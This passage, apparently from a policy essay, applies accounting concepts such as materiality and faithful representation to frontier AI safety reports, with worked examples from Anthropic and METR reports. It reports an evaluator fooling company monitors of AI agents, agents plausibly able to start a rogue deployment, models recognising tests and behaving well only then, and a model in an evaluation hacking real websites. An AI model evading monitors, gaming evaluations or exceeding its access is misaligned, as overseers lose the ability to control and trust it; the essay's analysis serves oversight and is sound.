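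Young argues that standard setters got around this ignorance by constructing a hypothetical reader. They assumed that different readers wanted much the same information, doubted that real readers knew what they needed, and replaced them with the rational investor of economic theory. The FASB could then state what users needed without asking them. Young examined the FASB's first 133 standards and found that it rarely supported such statements with evidence.

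The latest of those standards dates from the late 1990s, and the FASB has since done more to consult investors, setting up an advisory council of users in 2002. An imagined reader may also be better than none, as the retreat over the investment tax credit suggests. But "the public" is even vaguer than "the investor", and a drafter could easily attribute to it whatever needs suit the draft. One precaution is to ask officials, customers and journalists which facts in past system cards changed what they did, and what they looked for but could not find.

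If reports should serve those who cannot demand answers, the people exposed to the risk have the best claim to be the primary users of a safety report. Few of them will read a hundred-page system card. IPSASB accepts that some readers of government accounts need an adviser, and a safety framework could likewise name as primary users both exposed people and those who judge the risk for them, such as public authorities, independent researchers and journalists. Customers and investors could still use the report, but a developer could not omit information merely because it did not affect customers or investors.

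### One public report or several tiers

This definition puts a government biologist and a retired bus driver in the same group, which is the kind of lumping together that Young criticises. Accounting gives everyone the same document. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose sending different information to different recipients:

- Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, including training runs that have not yet finished.
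- Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive evidence of risks and harms, including test results, dangerous capabilities and near misses.
- The same three groups would receive descriptions of safeguards, security and internal governance.

A developer would receive information from its competitors only if it contributed some of its own, which gives companies a reason to take part. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a new method of alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) is both a safeguard that competitors should learn about and a commercially valuable advance.

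This scheme does not include the public among the report's recipients. Experts would advise governments on the public's behalf, but ordinary residents could not tell whether the experts had advised them well. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds a public tier. A developer might publish a general account of what it uses its internal models for, and tell regulators or trusted outsiders exactly where in the training process those models are used and how much freedom they have.

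The state laws already divide information in roughly this way, with public reports on released models and confidential summaries on internal use. Tiers suit different readers, but they also let a company disclose bad news only in the confidential version. A framework can reduce this danger by requiring the public version to support the same overall conclusion as the confidential one, which would differ only in containing more detail and evidence.

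### A single model or the whole company

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, which means making it available to a third party. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without having to publish a report on it.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why reporting on internal use matters. Companies usually use their most capable models internally first. Anthropic, for example, used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Internal models may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and staff sometimes use versions without the usual safety filters.

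METR used the company as the unit of reporting in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. It assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

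Some of the evidence would fit poorly in a report on a single model. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, testing the monitors, the software that watches the company's AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that he disabled or fooled them with modest effort, although they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. The strength of the monitors affects the risk from every model the company runs. For risks from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, METR argues that periodic assessments of companies are much more promising than assessments of one model at release.

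The pilot also shows how hard such a report is to obtain. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have withdrawn without METR disclosing that it had. METR let companies redact or anonymise facts about themselves, left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore learn more from the public report about the industry than about any one company. The report does include a useful statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A standard could require a similar statement from an independent assessor who has seen both the public and the confidential versions.

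A related paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. American law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

Choosing the company leaves open how often it must report. Delaney and colleagues suggest three questions:

1. Does an internal system pose more risk than anything the developer has released to the public? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have undergone a new type of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
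2. If so, has this undermined the developer's last safety case? The developer then sends the regulator an update within 14 days.
3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? A routine report is due, in case many small changes have added up.

A serious and unforeseen incident should trigger an update, but fixing a bug or adding one tool would not. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report on only its riskiest internal model if the developer explains why the argument also covers the others.

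Their test for acceptable risk is more doubtful. They ask whether internal use adds meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, a company could pass this test every time while the total risk kept growing. A company-level report should therefore state the overall risk as well as the risk added by internal use.

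The company is a better basic unit for reporting than the individual model, but customers still need facts about the model they use, and the risk of misuse by outsiders depends heavily on what the company has released. In financial reporting, corporate groups publish accounts for the whole group and give separate figures for their main lines of business. A developer could similarly publish a regular report on the whole company, with a section for each important model, and issue an update whenever it releases a new model. The framework would also need to define what counts as part of the company, for example by including subsidiaries and contractors who can access unreleased models.

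### Predictive and confirmatory value

Once the readers and the reporting unit are settled, a drafter can ask which information is relevant. In FASB's and IPSASB's terms, information has predictive value if it can help readers predict events, and confirmatory value if it can confirm or correct their earlier views.

Information can have predictive value without being a forecast. If tests show that a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, readers can expect that attackers with access to the model may find them too. If the developer predicted that its safeguards would block nearly all attempts to misuse this ability, a count of the attempts that succeeded in the next six months would have confirmatory value, because readers could use it to check the prediction.

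The same fact often serves both purposes, as the count of successful attempts also helps readers predict the next six months. IPSASB notes that current information can help readers correct forecasts in earlier reports. A developer that writes a new system card for each model may never return to its old predictions, so a framework might require each report to compare the previous report's main predictions with what happened. This would also support accountability by helping readers judge whether to trust the company's next forecast.

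### Financial materiality and materiality by effect on others

Many facts are relevant in general but too minor to be material to a particular report. The accounting boards define materiality in slightly different words. Under FASB's definition, an omission or misstatement is material if it is large enough, in the circumstances, that correcting it would probably have changed or influenced a reasonable person's judgement. Under the IASB's, information is material if a company could reasonably be expected to influence primary users' decisions by omitting, misstating or obscuring it.

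"Probable" sets a higher bar than "could reasonably be expected". A safety framework has reason to prefer the lower bar, because wrongly omitting a fact may put lives at risk, while including an unnecessary one usually takes only some of the reader's time. The IASB's word "obscuring" is also useful for long documents such as system cards, since a developer can technically disclose a failed test in an appendix that hardly anyone will read. IPSASB's 2023 update uses similar wording and also covers information that could influence the organisation's accountability.

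Each definition depends on whose judgement counts. American securities law uses the judgement of a reasonable investor. This is financial materiality, and its supporters argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Others want companies to report serious effects on people even if those effects never cost the company anything. This is usually called impact materiality, and requiring both is called double materiality.

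In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the harm from AI is reflected in what companies disclose to investors. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks disclosed in the filings into the same 24 types, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, so they could check when a company had disclosed that type of risk.

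| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure rates differed widely between kinds of harm. The filings disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

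Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. This gap also appeared within individual companies, so differences between firms do not fully explain it.

The matching was generous, since a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counted as disclosure of a specific error. The sample covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it excludes OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The study also lacks data on costs, so some undisclosed harms may have cost companies nothing, while others may have been financially material risks that companies failed to disclose.

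Unlike most of these incidents, a catastrophe could ruin the developer, so investors would care about it. But they can lose no more than they have invested. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance this year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage to everyone is $100 million. The expected loss to shareholders is at most $10 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which many investors would reasonably ignore. A safety report that used investors' test of materiality could therefore leave the risk out. Since the report's primary users are the people exposed to the risk, it needs to judge materiality by the effect on them.

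### Statutory definitions of catastrophic risk

"Effect on others" is too broad to serve as a test on its own. The state laws offer a starting point in their definitions of catastrophic risk, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as virtually identical. The California definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

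- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The laws measure harm to people and property in general, not investors' losses. Under the New York State Senate's text, for example, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property.

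Under a materiality test, an omitted fact could count as material if it might change a reader's view of how likely or severe such an event is. The test could also help courts and regulators interpret the statutory ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, since the laws do not define "materially". They also do not define "material risk" or set a minimum probability. A drafter can therefore use the definition of catastrophic risk to identify which harms matter, but not to decide how small a chance of them is worth reporting.

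The statutory definition also has gaps. If criminals use a model to steal $10 million from each of 1,000 businesses in separate attacks, the total is $10 billion, but no single incident reaches the threshold. The definition would also miss most of the social harms in the incident study. A framework could therefore treat everything the definition covers as important enough to report on, and allow other serious harms to qualify too.

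### A worked example

Suppose a developer's safety framework allows at most 5% of attacks to get past a safeguard against helping with biological weapons. The developer reports that 20 of 1,000 attacks (2.0%) succeeded. Its staff also tried 1,000 attacks with another method, and 60 (6.0%) succeeded, but the report does not mention this run.

The omission is material because someone who sees only the published figure will conclude that the safeguard is well within the limit, which they would not do if they knew about both runs. This is true even though a run of 1,000 attacks gives only a rough estimate. The true rate for the other method probably lies between about 4.5% and 7.5%, so it could be just under the limit, but a reader who knew about both runs could not assume that it is.

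Combining the runs would not solve the developer's problem. The combined success rate is 4.0% (80 of 2,000 attacks), which appears to meet the limit, but an attacker who knows both methods will choose the one that works better.

Now suppose the report left out only one successful attack, so the true figure was 21 of 1,000, or 2.1%. Repeating the test could easily change the result by more than that, and the reader's conclusion would stay the same. The practical danger also barely changes. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 33% chance of at least one success at a rate of 2.0% and a 35% chance at 2.1%, compared with 71% at 6.0%. The omission is immaterial unless the missing attack matters for some other reason.

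A numerical rule, such as reporting every difference of more than one percentage point, could leave out results that matter. A single missing attack would matter if including it raised the count from 50 to 51 and put the company over its limit. It would also matter if the 20 reported attacks had produced only vague fragments and the missing one had produced complete, workable instructions.

A broken commitment may matter even when it changes no figures. IPSASB notes that a failure to comply with the law or another authority may be material by its nature, whatever the amount. If the developer's safety framework required outsiders to run the test and employees ran it instead, readers would want to know, even if the result was exactly 2.0%.

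A large difference can also be unimportant. If the 60 successes came from an early version of the safeguard that the company replaced before anyone used the model, they may have little bearing on the current risk. The developer should also consider omissions together, because several unreported runs that each look minor could show that the safeguard is weakening.

### Possible wording

The following draft is illustrative, and no legislature or standard setter has adopted it.

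> A safety report serves the people whom a developer's models could harm and those who judge the risk on their behalf, including public authorities and independent experts. It helps them decide how to respond to the risk and hold the developer to its commitments. The report covers the whole company, including its subsidiaries and its internal use of AI, and gives separate information on individual models where their risks differ. Information is relevant if it can help these readers predict harm from the developer's models, or confirm or correct their earlier views of the risk or of the developer's conduct. Information is material if the developer could reasonably be expected to influence these readers' judgement by omitting, misstating or obscuring it. That judgement may concern the likelihood or severity of serious harm, including any catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or whether the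 developer has kept to the law, its safety framework and its stated limits. The developer judges materiality by the nature of the information as well as its size, and considers omissions together as well as separately. Information can be material even if it has no effect on the developer's finances.

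## Making the report complete, neutral and free from error

After a developer decides that a fact is relevant, it has to depict that fact completely, neutrally and without error. Readers cannot directly observe a model's abilities or the chance of harm, so they depend on how the developer describes its tests and the conclusions it draws from them.

### What a reader needs to interpret one result

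The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a table of test results on biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on a task that involved working out how to acquire a pathogen, above Anthropic's threshold for concern of 0.8. The score is labelled "pass@5", which usually means that the model had five attempts and needed only one success. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 38% of them would score about 0.91. A reader who missed the label might think the model succeeded on about 91% of its attempts.

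McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list the details that outsiders need in order to judge such a score. STREAM is a reporting standard that its authors developed with experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. Its criteria fall into six groups:

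| Group of criteria | What the reader needs to know | What Anthropic's table gives for the virology task |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test concerns, and what score would be worrying | Pathogen acquisition; 0.8 |
| Test construction and grading | How many items there are, who wrote them and how the developer marks answers | Three outside organisations helped develop the tasks; nothing on marking |
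| Elicitation | Which version of the model took the test, with what tools, attempts and safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6, five attempts; nothing on safeguards |
| Model performance | The score, the number of runs and the uncertainty | 0.912, with no range |
| Baseline | How people or other systems perform on the same test | A score for a weaker model; no human score |
| Interpretation | What the developer concludes, and what would change its mind | The model needs Anthropic's stronger safeguards |

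The table is a summary, and Anthropic puts more detail in its system cards. The gaps also matter less here because the company had already applied its stronger safeguards. A developer should disclose more about a result when a conclusion depends heavily on it. If the model had scored 0.75 and Anthropic had used that score to justify weaker safeguards, readers would have needed to know much more about the marking and the number of runs.

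The same table reports a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude without its safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, while those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic reports this as a 2.53-fold improvement, below its threshold of 2.8. But a 2.8-fold improvement would be a score of 70%, which is well within the range of 50% to 76%. The table does not include the number of participants or a definition of the 13 points. Anthropic does disclose that the trial used Claude Opus 4, an older model. Readers need to know this, although it doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would have performed.

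*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Tom Reed and two colleagues, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on example questions and test conditions. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so the typical report at the time was probably worse. Developers have some reason to withhold real questions, which could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. They could instead publish a harmless question of the same type.

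A developer can describe every test well and still leave out a major danger. Anthropic's February report lists classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers in real time, among its protections against biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges there without them. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse. In August, it wrote that the February report had not considered these platforms, and it raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

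STREAM concerns individual tests, so it would not have exposed this gap. A framework could also require a company to list every way that people, including contractors and staff, can access its models, along with the safeguards on each.

### Slant without false statements

A neutral report does not try to make readers more or less worried than the evidence warrants. A developer can breach neutrality just by choosing which tests to report. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer free to choose which result to publish will therefore have a reassuring one about two times out of three. It could guard against this by listing its tests before running them and then accounting for every one.

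A developer may also change the kind of evidence it uses over several years. As models improve, they reach the top of a test's scale and the test stops being informative. If the company has no harder test ready, it may turn to softer evidence such as staff opinion. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one of Anthropic's internal research suites, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic published the score but concluded from other evidence that the model did not match one. That may well be right, but the company should be equally willing to discount a score just below the limit, such as 0.587, when other evidence suggests that a model does match an entry-level researcher.

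The wording of a summary can slant it too. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

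The public wording is true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.1. A writer can check such a sentence by imagining that the result had fallen just on the other side of the threshold. If Anthropic would have described 2.03 as "about 2", it should describe 1.97 the same way.

Checking only unwelcome answers also introduces bias, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model could do a researcher's job and 80 do not, but one in five of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The company records 32 yes answers, 16 of them mistaken. If it rechecks only those 32, it will report 16 yes answers. If it rechecks everyone, it will also find the four people who answered no by mistake and report the true figure, 20. The one-sided check improves on the original count, but the errors it leaves all make the model look less capable.

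Neutrality also rules out deliberate exaggeration of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", while writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company said it had raised the rating because of uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. An estimate can legitimately include doubt about whether the argument behind it is sound, so the higher rating need not be an exaggeration. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August edition, supports the higher rating for this reason. A developer that makes such an adjustment should give both ratings, so readers can see how much of the change comes from new evidence and how much from doubt about the argument.

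According to the same commentary, Anthropic several times concedes an objection without changing its conclusion. A long list of limitations can make a report look balanced even if none of them affect its conclusions. For each serious limitation, the developer should say how much it lowers confidence in the conclusion, or why it does not.

### Labelling and explaining estimates

An estimate is free from error if the developer labels it as an estimate, explains it and carries it out properly. Anthropic's February report estimates how fast its models are improving, using measures such as how much more computing power an older model would need to match a newer one. The company's "best estimate" was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in this and called the work early-stage. Readers therefore know that this is an estimate, roughly where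 it comes from and how far to trust it. They could check it more easily later if Anthropic had also given a figure.

A report can describe a correct calculation wrongly. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because it had described a grading change for the BenchCAD benchmark that it had not yet applied to the published scores. Even if the scores were correct under the old grading, readers had the wrong explanation of what they meant. The same list of corrections changes the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section.

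Some errors are immaterial. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Publishing even minor corrections helps show that the company checks its work.

Accountants distinguish between revising an estimate because of new information and correcting an error that a company could have avoided with information it already had. If someone had invented a new way around Anthropic's safeguards in March, the company would have had reason to revise its estimate, but its February report would not have been wrong. The missing classifiers were different, because a setting in Anthropic's own systems had been switching them off since May 2025. A safety framework could make the same distinction, so that companies do not present avoidable errors as normal scientific progress.

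### When a test score does not describe real use

The accounting principle of substance over form requires a company to report what a transaction really is, whatever its legal label. In a safety report, a test score is the form, and the model's behaviour in the world is the substance. A reader who learns that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests in a test will naturally expect it to do the same with real users. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) therefore asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the uses it is meant to inform.

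The forecast can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model might then behave well during the test and differently elsewhere. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, but argues that the problem only partly undermines its assessments. The blogger thezvi replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

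This objection has force, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that an assessment passes 98% of the safe ones and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. It then passes 882 safe models and 20 dangerous ones, so about 2% of the models that pass are dangerous.

Now suppose that 90 of the dangerous models recognise the assessment and behave well during it. The assessment catches only eight of the other ten, so 92 dangerous models pass. Dangerous models make up 9.4% of those that pass, compared with 10% of all models before the assessment. The assessment still classifies most models correctly, but readers can learn almost nothing from a pass about whether a model is dangerous.

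A developer should therefore report how it looked for signs that the model recognised a test, how often it found them, and whether the model behaved differently when they were present. Finding no signs is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, because it may have done so without writing that down.

The developer may also be wrong about its own test. According to thezvi, in one evaluation that Anthropic ran, the model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a review it carried out after similar events at OpenAI. A report written before that review would have been wrong if it had described the evaluation as isolated from the outside world.

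Test material can also leak into a model's training data, so that a good score reflects practice on the test. Anthropic asked Claude to review a draft of the August report against the company's internal records. The Next Web reports that Claude found some evaluations had leaked into training data and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic said the criticisms were fair and published them, but did not revise the section first.

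A low score on a dangerous task may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better instructions, extra tools, more time or repeated attempts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) makes elicitation experiments part of designing an automated evaluation, before the main run. A report should state what the testers tried and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If a model scores 20% after one hour, 35% after two and 48% after four, 48% is not its limit.

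Other tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is in use. In the trial of biological weapons planning, participants used Claude without its safeguards, which most customers cannot do. The score is therefore a better measure of the model's ability than of the help an ordinary user would get. The developer should tell readers whether a result is likely to be higher or lower than it would be in real use, and why.

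### Reporting zero failures

Suppose a developer tries 300 attacks on a safeguard and none succeeds. It may be tempted to report a failure rate of 0%, but 300 trials cannot establish that. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

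The result is therefore still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. If people made a million similar attempts on the public version, about 10,000 could succeed. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit:

| Independent trials with no failures | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer wrote only 30 attacks and ran each one ten times, it may have learned little from the repetitions. If repeating an attack always gives the same result, the developer has only 30 useful trials and the limit is 9.5%.

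The limit also applies only to attacks like those the developer tried. It accounts for chance in the trials, but not for a more skilled attacker or a model that recognised the test. A faithful sentence might read: "We saw no failures in 300 independent trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1% for attacks of this kind (95% confidence)." The developer would then describe the attacks it did not try.

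### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The concern is that AI could take over enough research and development to speed up technical progress dramatically and upset the balance of power within or between countries. Anthropic believed that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, which it treated as an early proxy for other fields.

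The company's automated tests could no longer offer much support for this claim, because the model had come close to the top of one internal research suite and passed the limit on another. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The survey's key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

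Anthropic's risk report summarized a survey of 16 people by stating, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection, though one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card but left them out of the risk report's summary.

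METR made nine criticisms in its original review. It graded five as significant, meaning that they cast meaningful doubt on a claim, and four as minor. METR divided them between "analytical rigor" and "adequacy of information", but they can also be sorted by the parts of faithful representation:

| METR's criticism | METR's grade | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not consider AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it | Significant | Completeness |
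| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as an early proxy for other fields | Significant | Completeness |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Neutrality |
| The survey's title and wording could encourage staff to understate the model's abilities | Minor | Neutrality |
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Freedom from error (method) |
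| The sample has only 16 responses | Minor | Freedom from error (method) |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant | Freedom from error (description) |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements | Minor | Freedom from error (description) |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant | Substance over form |

The answer scale seems to be the most damaging problem. Anthropic would have published the same sentence whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1% or 45%. Asking 1,600 people the same question would not have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

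Even with a better scale, staff opinions are an uncertain guide to what a model can do. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. That trial tested older models and could not show that Anthropic's staff were wrong about Opus 4.6. But it gave METR good reason to doubt that the staff's answers were well calibrated, particularly for a new model that some of them might not have used for long.

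The evidence of slant is weaker. The employee survey included a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and a table labelled as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could anchor employees' answers. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees in the follow-up conversations, though it had received only summaries.

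Even if Anthropic ran its survey perfectly, the gap about partial automation would remain. METR gives the example of AI that writes all the code, runs every experiment and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. This would not be full automation, but it could still greatly speed up progress.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. Readers in February did not have those months of experience, so the report did not give them enough evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, though the conclusion may have been right.

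The weakness matters even if nothing went wrong with this model, because a company may use the same method again on a stronger one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk was still low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

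If Anthropic had printed the full answer scale, mentioned the missing reply and described the follow-ups, readers would have had an accurate account of the survey, but the survey still could not have supported the words "very low". Accountants who wanted "reliability" back made much the same complaint. A framework for safety reports can address it by requiring the conclusion, as well as the evidence, to be complete, neutral and free from error, so that a developer cannot claim more confidence than its evidence supports.

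METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May, under terms that gave Anthropic a veto over publication. One covers the report as METR originally received it. The other assumes that Anthropic will correct the report by saying that one participant never directly answered the question and by adding the word "modest". It is unclear whether Anthropic made these corrections. A copy of the February report on its website has the original wording but predates the review.

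### Possible wording

A clause on faithful representation might read as follows. It is only an illustration, and is not taken from any law or existing standard.

A safety report faithfully represents a risk if its account is complete, neutral and free from error. A complete account gives readers what they need to interpret each important result, including the model version, test conditions, number of trials, scoring method and the level that would cause concern. The developer also identifies the ways people can reach its models, the safeguards on each, and any important route to harm that it has not assessed. The account is neutral if the developer chooses, checks and describes evidence in the same way whether or not it is reassuring. The developer accounts for every test it planned and reports missing answers as missing. The account is free from error if the developer identifies estimates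 as estimates, explains a suitable method and applies it as described. The developer states the uncertainty in each estimate and does not report an absence of observed failures as a failure rate of zero. If the developer uses a test to predict how a model will behave in use, it explains why the prediction should hold, including whether the model may have recognised the test and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. The developer expresses no more confidence in a conclusion than the evidence in the report supports.

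## Making reports comparable across developers, models and time

A reader must compare results to know whether a risk is growing or whether one company manages it better than another. Those results may not measure the same thing, even if developers describe each test faithfully.

### Comparability, consistency and uniformity

In the IASB's framework, comparability is the goal and consistency is a means to it. Consistency means using the same method for the same item, from year to year or across companies. Consistency taken too far becomes mere uniformity, as when a seller quotes miles per gallon for both a petrol car and an electric one.

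Suppose two developers use the same test and both report that their models refused 99% of dangerous requests. One developer runs its model only on its own servers. The other has published its model's weights, so a skilled user can remove the refusals. Although the developers used a consistent method, the matching figures misleadingly suggest that the two models are equally hard to misuse. Readers also need to know how easily someone could remove each model's safeguards.

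Testing every model under the same limit can hide differences between them. Two models might both solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks when the tester allows 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With a million tokens, one might solve 32% and the other 70%. A rule that fixed the budget at 100,000 tokens for everyone would hide the fact that the second model is more dangerous.

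### One benchmark name, several measurements

Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of single tries at a task, and each try is independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. One developer could correctly report 20% and another 89% for the same model on the same task.

| Success rate on one try | At least one success in 5 tries | At least one success in 10 tries |
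|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 60% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that reports 89% over ten tries may therefore have a much weaker model than a competitor that reports 60% on one.

Readers can't simply convert one figure into the other, because a benchmark contains many tasks. An average of 20% could mean that the model has a 20% chance of solving each task, in which case ten tries raise its score to 89%. It could also mean that the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case ten tries leave the score at 20%. The ten-try score could also fall anywhere in between. A developer can resolve the ambiguity by publishing both figures, or the success rate for each task.

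Which figure matters more depends on the danger. Criminals who can test an attack on their own copy of a program can keep trying until something works, so the ten-try figure better reflects their chance of success. If a failed attempt would set off an alarm, the single-try figure may be the better estimate.

The number of tries is only one of the settings that readers need. STREAM asks for many of the others in chemical and biological tests, but they matter for any danger:

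| Setting | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developers update models without always changing the name, and may test an early version |
| Safeguards on or off | With safeguards off, the test measures what the model can do; with them on, what a user can get from it |
| Tools | A model that can search the web or run code may solve tasks that it could not solve alone |
| Time or token budget | A longer attempt leaves more room to find and fix mistakes |
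| Prompts | Detailed instructions or worked examples can raise a score |
| Sampling settings | "Temperature", for example, controls how much a model's answers vary |
| Tasks and scoring rule | A developer may use only part of a benchmark, or give credit for partial answers |

### What Evaluation Cards would standardise

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for recording test results, but leaves the choice of test to the evaluator. The format identifies each score by up to five parts: the family of benchmarks, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark itself, the subset of tasks and the scoring rule. In the paper's example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced portion of one benchmark in the MATH family.

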